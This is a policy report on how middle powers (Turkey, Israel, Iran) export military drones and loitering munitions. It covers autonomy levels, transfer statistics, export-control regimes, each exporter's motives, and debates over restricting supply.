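# Middle-power exporters and the spread of autonomous weapons

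## The weapons, their sellers and what autonomy means

Turkey, Israel and Iran rank with the United States and China among the world's main exporters of military drones. Turkish companies sell reusable aircraft that drop guided munitions. Israeli companies sell similar aircraft, along with smaller weapons that circle over an area and then dive on a target. Iran has supplied long-range drones that explode on impact to Russia and to armed groups in Iraq, Lebanon and Yemen, and some of these recipients now build their own. All three are middle powers, meaning states with regional influence and an arms industry but without the reach of the great powers (here the United States, China and Russia). Their success as sellers raises a question older than drones about what happens to control over a weapon when states other than the great powers can make and sell it.

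For a long time, only the United States, Israel and China had mature designs for the larger class of drone, according to *Uninhabited Middle East*, a chapter in a 2026 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, holds that Israel and the United States used their dominance to regulate the spread of drones until Iran, China and Turkey entered the market. The IISS chapter supports this only for the United States, which limited its exports. Israel sold and leased its drones to customers in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and benefited from American restraint. The spread was therefore probably less tightly controlled than CNAS suggests.

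Armies also use drones differently now. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) describes the Western model after 2001 as a Predator circling for hours over Waziristan or Yemen before it released a single missile at a named person. In Ukraine, two mobilised armies use up drones at the rate of artillery shells. A state that has learned to build cheap disposable drones may not need a supplier at all, while the buyer of a dozen expensive aircraft needs one for years.

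### Three kinds of weapon

Guidance is a better way to sort these weapons than the label "kamikaze drone", because guidance determines who picks the target and when. Newspapers tend to use that label for anything that explodes on impact.

An armed drone is a reusable uncrewed aircraft that releases weapons and returns to base. The usual examples are the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, made by Baykar. Both are medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. A crew on the ground flies the aircraft by radio or satellite link, watches its camera feed and decides when to fire. The crew can be far away. When two Belgian drones flew surveillance over the Mediterranean from Sicily in 2026, their pilots were at an air base in Belgium, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026).

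Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones are both single-use weapons, but they differ in whether an operator steers them after launch. A loitering munition sends video from its camera to an operator, who can search an area, wait, and steer the weapon into a moving target. A basic one-way attack drone flies without steering to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. The analyst Fabian Hinz (2026) makes this distinction in *Networking the Shahed*. Under it, the basic Shahed-136, the best-known Iranian weapon, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, is a one-way attack drone, although many reports call it a loitering munition.

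A loitering munition lets its operator choose a target after launch, but its radio link needs a clear line of sight to the ground station, which limits most types to several tens of kilometres without a relay. A one-way attack drone doesn't depend on such a link, so it can fly hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, but only to a fixed point.

Russia has been blurring the line between one-way attack drones and loitering munitions. By mid-2025, debris from some Geran-2s included thermal cameras and mesh-network modems, according to Hinz's article on the site Luftlage. In a mesh network each aircraft relays the others' signals, so a string of them can send back video from beyond the horizon, and signals can take another route if one drops out. This equipment makes the Geran-2 a loitering munition with an unusually long range. One reportedly struck a moving train in December 2025, roughly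 80 kilometres from the Belarusian border. LUCAS, a US drone modelled on the Shahed, goes further by carrying a Starlink satellite terminal. Modems and cameras of the quality found in the Geran-2 sell for thousands of dollars, while Ukrainian intelligence prices the drone at about $70,000. The modems seem to come from a single manufacturer.

Networking makes the Shahed less autonomous, if anything, because an operator can now choose the target in flight.

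### A scale of autonomy

A basic Shahed flies across a country with no one at the controls, but a person chose the spot it hits. To judge human control over a weapon, it helps to ask which decision has moved from a person to software. Four steps are enough to sort the weapons in this trade on that basis.

1. Navigating alone. The drone reaches a point that a person has set. Inertial sensors track its motion, and a satellite receiver corrects the error that builds up. Where jamming blocks the satellite signal, some drones compare the view from a camera with stored images of the ground.
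2. Holding a target that an operator has locked. The operator marks a truck, say, on the video screen. Software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers the munition into it, even if the radio link fails in the last seconds.
3. Recognising a class of target. Software matches sensor data to stored target types, which engineers call automatic target recognition, and flags whatever resembles a tank or a missile launcher. A person still has to approve the attack.
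4. Selecting and attacking without approval. The software recognises a target and the weapon attacks it, with nobody confirming. A drone at this step is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense: once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Cruise missiles have used step 1, matching camera images to stored ones, for decades, as IISS's *UAVs* (2026) points out in its chapter on Ukraine. Better hardware and software have now brought the method to small, cheap drones. It is still less reliable at low altitude and over terrain that has changed since the reference pictures were taken.

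At step 2 a person looks at a particular object and chooses it, whereas at step 3 people describe a kind of object in advance and the software finds objects that match. If the software then mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the only remaining safeguard is whoever is watching the screen, who must catch the error in the time available.

The same hardware can operate at step 3 or step 4, and the difference can be a software setting that removes the request for approval. Investigators can recover a camera and a processor from wreckage, but these parts will seldom show whether an operator had to approve the attack. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate their weapons' autonomy. For example, the Ukrainian GOGOL-M, a larger drone that launches small ones, is said to identify and engage targets autonomously, but IISS found few confirmed technical details. Some features of Israeli products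 are documented, including target lock on the Hero series of loitering munitions and recognition software on sale to at least one munitions maker, but it is harder to establish how autonomously exported weapons operate in use.

The scale covers the weapon in flight but not the planning beforehand. Decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or courses of action to commanders, can influence whom a drone attacks even when a crew flies it entirely by hand. Press reports describe one such Israeli system, Lavender, which identified people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. IISS thinks it very likely that Israel used such programmes to help select targets for drone strikes. A drone used in such a strike might still rank below step 2 on the scale.

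### The size of the trade

The most widely cited count is CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which Molly Campbell compiled. It lists 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes, armed and unarmed, between 1995 and 1 September 2023. A transfer can be a government or commercial sale, a lease, a gift, or one recipient passing drones on to another. Transfers have become more frequent, most visibly in Africa, where they rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year after.

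Two press reports on the dataset, JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* and Globes' *Israel ranked as world's top supplier of suicide drones* (2024), give the totals by seller. The last column below comes from a different count by the magazine *Military Africa*, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026). This count covers only Africa, but it records aircraft instead of deals and runs to 2026.

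| Seller | Armed drones, transfers 1995–2023 | Loitering munitions, transfers 1995–2023 | Drones of all types to Africa, units 1980–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | not in the top four | 291 |
| China | 34 | not in the top four | 587 |
| United States | 12 | 6 | 247 |
| Iran | 8 | 17 | no total given |
| Israel | 6 | 22 | 325 |

Turkey's lead in armed drones is recent. Globes reports that it entered the market only in 2018, and CNAS reports that it had overtaken China by 2021. The six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 all bought the TB2.

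*The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) puts Turkey's share of the global military drone market at 65 per cent. The same percentage appears in the CNAS findings, but only as Turkey's share of the 69 armed-drone sales made by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018. That count excludes Israel, Iran and all unarmed drones. Across the five sellers in the table and the whole period, Turkey made 47 of 107 armed-drone transfers, or 44 per cent. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, which charted the data independently, found that the United States and Israel rank ahead of Turkey once unarmed drones are included.

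CNAS treats loitering munitions and kamikaze drones as one category and names the Shahed among Iran's kamikaze exports. Under Hinz's distinction, some of Iran's 17 transfers would probably count as one-way attack drones instead, and Israel's lead in loitering munitions proper would be wider than the loitering-munition column shows.

CNAS worked from open sources, and governments keep many of these deals secret, so 633 is probably an undercount, according to The Filing Drawer. The secrecy is also uneven. Israel did not officially acknowledge until 2022 that its own forces used armed drones, so its figure of six armed-drone transfers is perhaps the least reliable in the table. The number of transfers is also a poor measure of quantity. Poland's order for 24 TB2s and Albania's for three would each count once, and so would an Iranian supply line that feeds a whole war. A count of aircraft exists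 for Africa, and it ranks the sellers differently, with China first by a wide margin.

The data also stop in 2023. The best newer figure for armed drones is in *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*, published in November 2026 by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against drone warfare. It counts 54 states that operate armed MALE drones, up from 20 at the start of 2021 and 43 at the end of 2023. Of the 28 states that began operating them in the past five years, 21 imported from Turkey. The spread has clearly slowed, and Drone Wars UK offers three possible reasons: Baykar may be short of production capacity, most states that want and can afford such drones may already have them, or buyers may be waiting to see how useful one-way attack drones are. If the last is right, the slowdown is partly an artefact of the count, which excludes one-way attack drones.

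The number of states with armed military drones can vary greatly with the definition used. The Australian Army Research Centre puts it at 118, more than twice the Drone Wars UK figure. The two organisations are very likely counting different classes of aircraft.

### What great-power control would mean

A great power controls the export of a weapon if it has licensing power, a veto or usable leverage over the sale. It has licensing power if the exporter needs its legal permission, and a veto if it can block another state's sale, for instance because its own companies supply the engine. It has leverage if it can threaten something the exporter needs, but the leverage is usable only if it would accept the consequences of carrying out the threat. A Turkish or Iranian drone full of American parts is not under American control if the United States cannot, or will not, stop the supply of those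 parts. A weapon spreads outside great-power control when no great power has any of these three kinds of control over its sale.

Export licensing allowed the United States to withhold its own armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, but not to stop the country from getting them elsewhere. Drone Wars UK records that the US State Department approved a sale of armed Reapers in July 2020, and that the Biden administration paused it after taking office. But the Emirates already had Chinese Wing Loong drones, and in September 2022 Turkish sources told Reuters that 20 TB2s had arrived.

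One of those alternatives came from China, a great power. China made 34 armed-drone transfers in the CNAS data, second only to Turkey. In Africa it supplied 587 drones, nearly as many as Israel and Turkey together, and Small Wars Journal reports that it attaches no human rights conditions. A good part of the spread therefore happened with the permission of a great power, though not the United States. The sales figures support the claim that the spread is out of Western hands much better than the claim that it is outside great-power control.

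Control can also pass to the new seller. An exporter can set conditions on who may use a weapon and how, and check after delivery that they are met, which is known as end-use control. It may also keep practical control through training, spare parts or crews, since whoever employs a drone's crew has a say in what it does. Satellite images from 2026 showed Turkish drones at a base of the Libyan National Army, which holds eastern Libya. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably fly them, because the army is not known to have the expertise.

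States have also tried to exercise control together:

- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of 35 states that coordinate limits on exports of missiles and large drones.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal group whose members agree control lists for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.
- The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary agreement on restraint and openness about ballistic missiles.
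- The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 obliges its parties to assess arms exports and sometimes to refuse them.
- A UN arms embargo is a binding ban on supplies to or from a state or group, usually with a Panel of Experts, independent investigators who report breaches to the Security Council.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty framework under which states have discussed autonomous weapons, deciding by consensus.

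None of these is a binding instrument specifically for armed drones. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) review of 2025, finds that the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Hague Code each cover only parts of the problem. Part of the difficulty is that states wrote many of their rules assuming they could tell a missile from an aircraft, but better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones increasingly like short-range missiles.

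## Why Turkey, Israel and Iran export, in their own terms

All three countries built up their arms industries after foreign suppliers stopped or restricted sales to them. France, then Israel's main source of weapons, stopped deliveries in 1967. The United States and European countries restricted sales to Turkey after it sent troops into Cyprus in 1974, and Iran lost its American supplier with the revolution of 1979. An industry that can replace a lost supplier is expensive, and few countries buy enough for their own forces to sustain one, so foreign sales help pay for it. Most of Turkey's and Israel's case for exporting, and some of Iran's, follows from this.

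### Turkey

Turkey flew foreign drones for about twenty years before it had a good one of its own. *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports*, a 2023 commentary by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, dates the start to 1993, when the army began using American GNAT 750s to watch the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. In 2010 Turkey bought ten Herons from Israel. Both were surveillance drones, and the United States declined to sell Turkey armed Predators or Reapers. By then Turkey was already developing an alternative. In 2004 the state procurement agency, now the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), had opened large tenders to private companies for the first time, and the companies that benefited are among today's leading drone makers.

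Later refusals strengthened the case for making everything at home. NATO allies restricted arms exports again after Turkey's 2019 operation in north-eastern Syria. The United States put sanctions on the SSB in 2020 and excluded Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, both over its purchase of a Russian air defence system. Canada stopped supplying the TB2's camera and targeting sensors after Azerbaijan used the drone in Nagorno-Karabakh. Crisis Group thinks each round of sanctions boosted domestic production. In 2021 President Erdoğan promised to keep investing "until we completely free our country from foreign dependence", but Turkish drones still contain imported engines and sensors.

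The Turkish drone maker Baykar (2026) put its foreign sales for 2025 at $2.2 billion, or 88 per cent of its revenue, and counted 37 countries with contracts for the TB2, the larger Akıncı or both. The company says that since 2003 it has financed every project from its own resources and earned 83 per cent of its revenue abroad. If so, foreign armies have paid for most of the development of Turkey's own drones. Eralp (2026), in *Turkey's Drone Industry at a Strategic Crossroads*, gives the state more credit, citing sustained government support, privileged access to research and a permissive export policy. Selçuk Bayraktar, who runs the company with his brother Haluk, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law. Both accounts can be true, because Baykar may have paid for its own research and still owe its early orders and export permits to the government.

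Turkey's export total for 2025 is slightly uncertain. Haluk Görgün, the head of the SSB, put defence and aviation exports at $10.05 billion in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's defense, aviation exports cross $10B threshold in 2025* (2026), and at $10.54 billion four weeks later in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye sets sights on higher defense, aerospace exports* (2026). Both times he said exports had grown by about 48 per cent. Growth of 48 per cent from the 2024 total of $7.1 billion gives about $10.5 billion, so the higher figure is probably the better one. Baykar's share was about a fifth, down from a third in 2023, because the rest of the industry has grown faster. Exports rose another 25 per cent in the first eleven months of 2026, to $9.3 billion, according to Anadolu Agency's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*.

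Turkish officials also want influence. Many told Crisis Group that the government has tried to reposition Turkey as an influential mid-sized power in a multipolar world, and drone deals have accompanied its reconciliation with former adversaries. The United Arab Emirates reportedly planned to buy 120 TB2s, and Saudi Arabia signed a large contract in 2023 that includes production with Baykar. A TB2 costs around $5 million, against an estimated $20 million for a Reaper, so a buyer can risk losing one. Turkish companies may also share more know-how than their competitors, and some station staff in the buyer's country for a year or more. The companies use what these staff learn about heat, humidity and terrain in their designs. The buyer comes to rely on Turkey for ammunition, maintenance and software upgrades.

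#### The weapons at SAHA 2026

Iran's drones influenced Baykar's newest products. Soylu reports in *How Turkey's new 'kamikaze' drones may outclass Iran's Shahed* that Turkey studied "kamikaze" drones closely after seeing how effective the Iranian ones were, and that several Turkish companies are developing similar weapons. Baykar was the first of them, and it brought three such drones to SAHA 2026, an arms fair in Istanbul in May.

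| Weapon | Range | Payload | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 2,000 km | 200 kg | can hit the target itself or return for reuse |
| Mizrak | over 1,000 km | 40 kg | one variant has a radio-frequency seeker |
| Sivrisinek | up to 1,000 km | over 20 kg | estimated price $25,000–30,000 |
| Shahed-136, for comparison | 2,000 km | 50 kg | in use in Ukraine and the Gulf |

A source familiar with the drones told Soylu that large numbers of Sivrisineks could saturate the air defences, Mizraks could destroy what was left of them, and K2s could then bomb the undefended targets while a TB2 directed the attack from a safe distance. Breaking Defense's *Baykar unveils K2 Kamikaze drone with AI, swarming capabilities* (2026) quotes Baykar's description of the K2 as part of a "cost-effective defense solutions strategy". The Sivrisinek fits that description better than anything else in the range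 because of its price.

The Sivrisinek also shows that "one-way attack drone" and "loitering munition" can describe two versions of the same aircraft. Sauer (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, lists a simple version that steers by satellite navigation and has a data link with a range of little more than 10 kilometres. The better version adds a camera with AI guidance and can relay video through other Baykar drones, but its flight range is 100 kilometres shorter. Sauer calls the Sivrisinek a joint Turkish–Pakistani project, while Baykar calls it indigenous.

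The makers' claims about autonomy warrant more caution. Baykar (2026) says that a demonstration on 17 April, in which five K2s and ten Sivrisineks flew in formation, included automatic target detection and strikes. In *MIZRAK Intelligent Loitering Munition to Debut at SAHA 2026* (2026), Baykar promises "fully autonomous missions". Neither statement makes clear whether a person has to approve an attack. Formation flying is mostly a navigation problem, so it is poor evidence about targeting. Hursit Dingil, a Turkish specialist on Iran's military who rates the new drones above the Shahed, told Soylu that it remains to be seen whether AI and simple airframes will work together efficiently in combat.

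#### African and NATO customers

Military officials from Sudan and Rwanda attended the same fair as Turkey's NATO partners. Turkey is now the third-largest arms supplier to sub-Saharan Africa, behind Russia and China, according to SIPRI figures reported by The National, an Emirati newspaper. Meanwhile, Baykar has bought the Italian aircraft maker Piaggio Aerospace and formed a joint venture with Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company, to build drones to NATO standards.

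Eralp argues that Turkey cannot keep satisfying both its African buyers and its European partners. Turkish drones sell in Africa partly because they come with few political conditions, while European partners will want export controls and more openness about supply chains. He recommends choosing NATO, and the overall sales figures seem to support him. Görgün put exports to the European Union, NATO countries and the United States at 56 per cent of the 2025 total. But that total also includes ships, munitions and other products, and when Görgün spoke of new drone contracts, he named the Gulf and Africa. Stricter conditions would probably hurt the drone makers much more than the Turkish arms industry as a whole.

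Turkey already gives up some business to keep Western-aligned customers. Russian and Iranian companies were absent from the SAHA fair, and an industry source told The National that the customers Turkey really wants would stay away if those companies came. Even without them, Baykar alone signed deals worth at least $8 billion at the fair, more than three times its 2025 exports.

### Israel

The Israeli government openly makes the economic argument for exports. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) reports $19.2 billion of contracts for 2025 and describes exports as a cornerstone of the armed forces' build-up at a time when money is short. The ministry's director general, Amir Baram, says the budget for this build-up "relies heavily" on foreign partnerships. He also wants more production lines so that Israel can be independent in critical munitions and interceptors.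 Foreign orders can keep such lines open in peacetime, when the Israeli army would not buy enough to justify them.

Exporters also argue that buyers want weapons that have worked in a war. Israel's defense ministry attributes strong demand to Israeli forces' operations since October 2023, including the June 2025 war with Iran, and to the "combat-proven" performance of Israeli systems. Turkish companies also benefit when their weapons are used in war. One industry representative told Crisis Group that no advertising campaign could have matched the videos of TB2s hitting Russian tanks in Ukraine.

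A war record can also drive customers away. *Israel's Rising Defence Exports Amidst Regional Conflicts* (Rajiv, 2026) reports that Spain cancelled a purchase of Israeli anti-tank missiles and that Slovenia banned all arms trade with Israel in August 2025, although a new government later reversed the ban. Europe's share of Israeli defence export contracts fell from 54 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025, according to *Israel Defense Exports Update*, slides from SIBAT, the defence ministry's export directorate. That implies a drop from about $8.0 billion to $6.9 billion, even though the worldwide total grew by 30 per cent. Politics may explain part of the drop, but the timing of a few very large deals may also have contributed, since contracts worth $100 million or more made up 53 per cent of the 2025 total.

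Drones are a small part of this success. They made up a quarter of contracts in 2022, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), but only 4 per cent in 2025. Globes' *Israel's defense exports hit new record in 2024* gives the shares in between and calls the trend worrying. The dollar values in the table below are the shares multiplied by SIBAT's totals. The ministry rounds its percentages, so these values are approximate, especially for 2024.

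| Year | All contracts | Drones' share | Implied value of drone contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.4 billion | 9% | $1.0 billion |
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | 25% | $3.1 billion |
| 2023 | $13.1 billion | 4% | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $14.8 billion | 1% | $0.15 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | 4% | $0.8 billion |

The fall to 2025 is smaller when measured from 2021, at about a quarter, because 2022 was an exceptional year. Janes, a defence information company, found that drone contracts tripled in 2022. Still, Israel has clearly not shared in the boom that Baykar reports.

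These figures may also leave out loitering munitions, the type of drone in which Israel leads. The ministry's list has no line for them, and the ministry doesn't say in its releases where it counts them. They could be under "drones and UAVs", "missiles, rockets and air defense systems" or "ammunition and armaments". Shephard Media's *Israel Aerospace Industries signs two loitering munitions deals* values those deals at $145 million, about as much as the whole drone line for 2024. If the ministry counts such weapons as missiles, they are part of its largest category, which made up 29 per cent of contracts in 2025, and the drone share is a poor measure of Israel's place in this trade.

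The Israeli and Turkish totals are also not directly comparable, because Israel counts contracts signed in a year, while Turkey's headline figure is for goods and services exported. New Turkish contracts in 2025 came to $17.9 billion, close to Israel's $19.2 billion.

### Iran

Iran's case for drones starts with its inability to buy a modern air force. Its best-known combat aircraft are American jets from before 1979, and sanctions have made them hard to maintain and even harder to replace. The Shahed-136 drone carries a 50-kilogram warhead up to 2,000 kilometres and needs no pilot or runway. It cannot defend Iranian airspace or hit most moving targets, but it gives Iran an affordable way to strike distant cities and bases.

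Iran does not publish export totals like those of Turkey and Israel, and its officials have been evasive about Russia, its most important customer. In November 2022 Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, then foreign minister, acknowledged that Iran had supplied Russia with a small number of drones, but said it had done so before the invasion of Ukraine. This account of Iran's reasons therefore relies largely on its actions and on outside analysts' interpretations of them.

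Iran's sales to states, the more conventional part of its exports, bring in money that sanctions make hard to earn elsewhere and give it something to offer larger partners. According to CNAS (2022), such deals typically help to pay for research and development, and can win concessions, strengthen military ties and counter rivals. A customer such as Russia also gives Iran evidence of how its weapons perform against modern air defences.

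Iran gives weapons to armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen largely as aid, so the return is military. An ally with long-range drones can threaten Israel, Saudi Arabia or shipping in the Red Sea, and an enemy considering an attack on Iran has to allow for a response from several directions. Iran can also deny responsibility for a particular strike, more plausibly if the group assembles the drones itself. Iran sees arming these groups as a way to deter attack without a modern air force or a great-power ally bound to defend it, while the states within range see it as a way to wage war without being held responsible.

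The 2026 war used up weapons that Iran might otherwise have supplied to others. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February, and by 8 May Iran had fired 2,263 drones at the United Arab Emirates alone, according to The National. It also attacked Kuwait, Qatar and Israel. Middle East Eye reported a US assessment that Iran still had half its missile launchers and drones. That would be enough to keep supplying armed groups, which need far fewer drones than Russia does. Iran's ability to sell in bulk depends more on its factories than on its stockpile. Russia is less exposed to an interruption in Iranian supply than it was in 2022, because it now builds the Geran-2 itself.

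The war also showed what cheap drones can do, though other countries may profit from this more than Iran does. Turkish companies told The National that regional demand for air defence and anti-drone systems had surged since the war began. A government that wants a drone like the Shahed can now go to Baykar and avoid buying from a country under sanctions.

### Do drone sales come with wider ties?

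Turkey and Iran both expect influence in return for their drones. The American political scientists Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe looked for signs of this in *Diplomatic Drones?* (2026), a European Journal of International Security article summarised by India's World. They used SIPRI's database to study 275 military drone transfers by the five main sellers between 2001 and 2023. For each transfer, they recorded whether the buyer also bought radars, crewed aircraft, electronic warfare equipment (which jams or deceives enemy radars and radios) or counter-drone systems from the same seller, at the same time or within three years. They also searched news reports for agreements on training, joint operations and joint investment. Nobody can measure leverage directly, so they treated these additional purchases and agreements as signs that the seller was trying to gain it.

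| Seller | Drone transfers | With electronic warfare equipment | With joint investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 101 | 30% | 36% |
| United States | 82 | 43% | 2% |
| Turkey | 42 | 83% | 38% |
| China | 39 | 51% | 15% |
| Iran | 11 | 36% | 36% |

Turkey bundles the most with its drones. Besides the electronic warfare equipment, it sold counter-drone systems to all its drone customers and agreed to train crews in 24 per cent of cases, against about 2 per cent for Israel and the United States. Iran stands out for joint operations, which accompanied 27 per cent of its transfers. Syria and Hezbollah were prominent partners. Boyle and Wolfe conclude that Turkey, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran are "hegemonic" exporters, which use sales to build regional influence. They class Israel as an "industrial" exporter, interested mainly in profit and market access, and the United States as a "restrictive"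 one that sells mostly to allies.

They then tested whether the seller's identity still mattered after controlling for the buyer's military spending and whether the buyer was a democracy. Eight of their 35 statistical models showed a significant effect. Chance alone would produce two to four, depending on the threshold, so there is probably a real effect. The result is firmest for Turkey and weakest for Iran, whose 27 per cent is three of eleven transfers. They also left out loitering munitions for lack of reliable data, although these outnumber armed drones among both Iran's and Israel's transfers in the CNAS count. The labels for those two countries are therefore based on armed drones, the less distinctive part of what they sell.

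Bundling shows that a seller is trying to gain influence, not that it has succeeded. It may also reflect existing friendship, since friendly governments tend to trade more of everything, including drones. Boyle and Wolfe checked for this by controlling for earlier defence agreements, and their main findings held, although their data on such agreements end in 2010. Their case study of Pakistan shows how weak the tie between buyer and seller can be. Pakistan bought more than a hundred Chinese drones between 2011 and 2019, then had to keep buying Chinese missiles for some of them despite a high failure rate. It responded by turning to Turkey. The success of the middle powers has given most buyers a second supplier, which makes it hard for any one seller to keep them dependent.

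### Arguments the three share, and the first objections

Self-defence is the most sympathetic of the shared arguments. Some Turkish officials told Crisis Group that drones can lower the risk of escalation, at least in the short run, because they let a weaker state deter a stronger one. Ukraine, which used TB2s against the Russian invasion in 2022, is the best example. Israel says much the same about its own forces, and Iran about its allies. But neighbours can buy drones too. When Morocco acquired TB2s in 2021, Algeria responded by ordering drones of its own, including the Anka-S and the Aksungur, which are also Turkish. Turkey's industry thus gained both countries as customers, but it is doubtful that either became safer.

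The exporters can also appeal to sovereign equality. If the United States may make and sell armed drones, so may other states. Crisis Group imagines the Turkish government reasoning that it has every right to a share of the market, and that Russia, China or Iran would step in if it held back. An equal right to sell, however, does not make every sale acceptable. The argument about competitors is also hard to reconcile with the sales pitch that no competitor can match Turkish drones' combination of price and performance. If that is true, a Turkish refusal would have some effect, because some buyers would be left with something worse or more expensive. Iran has a further difficulty, because sovereign equality does not support arming groups that fight against a state.

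There is plenty of evidence for the complaint about double standards. The United States, whose own drone strikes have killed civilians, has criticised Turkish sales to Ethiopia. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 licences for arms exports to Israel in 2024, citing a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, yet European customers still signed more than a third of Israel's export contracts the following year. Iran can add that Western states arm Ukraine while punishing Iran for arming Russia. But inconsistency is a reason to hold everyone to the standard, including the critics, and does not excuse any particular sale. Iran's comparison is also flawed, because Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian invasion.

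## Three views on supply: restrict it, compete for buyers, or accept the spread

Turkey can defend its drone sales by arguing that other countries would make them if it didn't. Analysts disagree about whether that is true, and much of their advice depends on their answer. Some want sellers to turn away more customers. Others want the United States to sell more, so that fewer buyers go to Turkey or China. Still others think governments can do little about supply and should prepare for most armies and many armed groups to have drones. Few analysts hold only one of these views. CNAS, for example, has recommended both looser American exports and better defences.

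### Restrict supply

Few countries export armed drones, so a government that wants to slow their spread has only a few others to persuade. CNAS counted 69 armed-drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey and China made more than nine in ten of those sales, so stricter export policies in the two countries would affect most new buyers.

A seller also keeps some influence over its customers. Only Turkish companies make the guided micro-rockets that fit some Turkish drones, according to Crisis Group, so Turkey could respond to misuse by withholding ammunition as well as new drones.

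Crisis Group wants Turkey to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, which it has signed, and to enforce it strictly. It also recommends that Turkey oversee more closely how customers use its drones, and that it work with NATO partners on ways to protect civilians and avoid escalation. Crisis Group considers responsible exporting the most that anyone can realistically request, so it doesn't ask Turkey to stop exporting. Turkey and the United States are the only NATO members outside the treaty, so Washington is badly placed to press for ratification.

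Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* goes further and calls for an end to drone exports to combatants in civil wars such as Sudan's. It argues that a weaker side with enough drones can avoid defeat without being able to win, which turns the war into one of attrition. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, writing for the site Lawfare, also think drones make conflicts longer, deadlier and harder to resolve. If they are right, ending drone exports to both sides should shorten wars as well as slow the spread of the weapons.

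Another proposal is to bring more sellers into the export regimes. *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, an early Lawfare essay, criticized the absence of China, India, Iran and Israel from the MTCR. But membership alone would not achieve much. Turkey is a member, but its armed drones fall below the regime's size threshold, at least as the United States interprets it.

Turkey has held back in one good example. In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the war in Tigray. Both governments denied it, but a Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism. So pressure can work, but here it did not work for long, since Ethiopian media reported in January 2024 that the larger Akıncı drone had arrived.

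Goxho doubts that sellers will restrain themselves, because they gain money and influence from each sale and nothing from oversight that might interrupt the next one. She says Turkey sells to African states without human rights conditions. The Turkish government disputes this. It told Crisis Group that the defence ministry reviews each sale with other agencies, that Turkey refuses countries it expects to break humanitarian law, and that its contracts forbid attacks on civilians. Crisis Group adds that all exporters struggle to control weapons after delivery, and that commercial and political interests often stop them from cancelling later sales. Collective restraint has a poor record too. In 2016 the Obama administration sought common export standards and 53 countries backed the idea, but the talks produced nothing and China never joined them, according to the Center for Public Integrity's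 *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*.

Supporters of restriction can reply that sellers may limit exports out of self-interest. Turkey wants European partners and NATO customers, who can penalize it for careless exports. Even an imperfect refusal can help, because a buyer that waits a year longer, or settles for a drone its crews cannot keep flying, can do less harm in the meantime.

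This reply works better for direct sales than for the war in Sudan, where much of the supply reportedly comes through intermediaries. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army, have used Chinese-made drones. The Arab Center cites reports that the United Arab Emirates supplied them through countries such as Chad and Libya, but the Emirates deny this. Turkish TB2 drones have reportedly reached the army through Egypt. A Chinese or Turkish refusal to sell to Sudan would not have stopped either delivery. To stop them, the maker would have had to forbid its first customer to pass the drones on, and then check that the customer complied.

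A ban on arming any combatant would also cover governments under attack. When forces from eastern Libya advanced on Tripoli in 2019, Turkish drones helped the UN-recognised government hold the city. Supporters of a ban have to either accept that such governments would lose this help or limit the ban to certain parties. If they limit it, every supplier will probably claim that its own client qualifies for an exception.

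### Compete for buyers

The American case for selling more began as an argument about non-proliferation. Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject, made it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to refuse most exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. States set that threshold in the 1980s to control nuclear-capable missiles, but many slow surveillance and strike drones now meet it. Ford argued that refusal kept members out of a growing market and left it to the least responsible sellers, naming China and Iran. The United States, he argued, would instead assess the risk of diversion, demand assurances about use, monitor the drones where appropriate, and forbid buyers to arm unarmed drones without permission.

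In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) found that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States exported to only one country, France. Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones, and over the whole period non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to obtain them. American restraint thus affected which countries got armed drones much more than how many did.

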